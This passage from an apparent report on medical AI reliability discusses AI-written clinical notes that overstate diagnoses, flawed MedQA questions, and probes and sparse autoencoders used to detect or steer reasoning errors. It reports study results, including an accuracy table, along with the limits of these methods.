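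AI-written notes could make this problem worse. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines what happens when models read earlier AI-written notes that are padded or overstate diagnoses. Suppose a doctor writes "possible appendicitis" and a model summarizes this as "appendicitis". If the summary enters the record, the next model can cite it as evidence for the diagnosis. The study's checker compares claims with a summary by the treating clinician and counts a change in certainty as a contradiction, so it would catch the missing "possible" if the doctor's wording is still available.

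Records can also be incomplete in ways that neither a reader nor a model can detect from the text. Liu, Liu and Wright traced the 63 MedQA questions that o1 answered wrong back to the question banks that MedQA had copied. Fourteen of the copied questions lacked a necessary figure, and another 12 were ambiguous and had since been corrected in the source. One question about a woman with heartburn depended on a chest scan that the text never mentioned, and the researchers could find that gap only by consulting the original. Neither o1 nor o3-mini flagged any of these 26 questions as faulty, and GPT-5.2 flagged six.

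### Reading the model's internal states

A probe predicts errors from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for every token. In its simplest form, it multiplies the hidden state *h* by a list of learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and converts the result to a probability:

*P*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Training a probe requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need those labels. It learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of patterns, of which only a few are active at a time:

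*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d*ᵢ is a learned pattern and *f*ᵢ is its strength, usually zero. Researchers call these patterns features and try to work out what each one represents by examining the text that activates it. Ideally a feature corresponds to a single concept, such as the absence of fever.

Tan and colleagues found that a probe can help detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, even when they trained the probe on trivia and tested it on school science. Those results do not show how well a probe would work on clinical explanations.

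In their medical study, Liu, Liu and Wright used a sparse autoencoder to change a model's reasoning, not to detect errors. They trained it on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1, using general conversations, general reasoning traces and medical traces that ended in correct answers. They looked for the features most active around words typical of reasoning, and strengthened those features while the model answered questions.

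| Question set | Accuracy without the change | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |

The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA were statistically significant, but the researchers did not compare them with the effect of strengthening random features. The explanations became longer but no more truthful. On MedQA, a judge model found an average of about 2.6 false claims per trace before and after the change.

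The researchers also sorted the leading features into groups, such as one that seemed to focus the model on important findings, and matched some groups to types of reasoning error. The match is only suggestive, because the errors came from o1 and the features from a much smaller model. Testing the features as an error detector would require measuring their activity on right and wrong traces from the same model, then calculating an AUROC on new questions.

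The features carried over better between similar tasks. At high strength, 13 of the 20 most useful features for MedQA were also among the top 20 for MedMCQA, another set of exam questions. Only four of those 13 were also in the top 20 for PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. A detector built from features that work on exam questions might therefore need retesting before anyone used it on, say, discharge summaries.

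Signals may not carry over between models either. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) compared two medical models by training sparse autoencoders on text from 50,000 clinical notes. In MedGemma-27B, the strongest features represented particular words, and weaker ones represented their meaning in context. OpenBioLLM-70B spread information more evenly. The researchers warn that a change that helps one model could harm another. A detector that used only the strongest features might work on one model but miss clinically important information in the other.

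Another limit is that these checks require access to a model's hidden states. Outside researchers have that access for models with downloadable weights but not for GPT-5, so a hospital that uses GPT-5 could not apply such a check itself.

Even full access to a model's hidden states may not reveal that a claim is false if the model has learned it as firmly as a true one. Hidden states also contain no information about the patient that the model never received. If the record held another patient's negative pregnancy test, the hidden states could not show that the young woman was pregnant, but a repeat test could.
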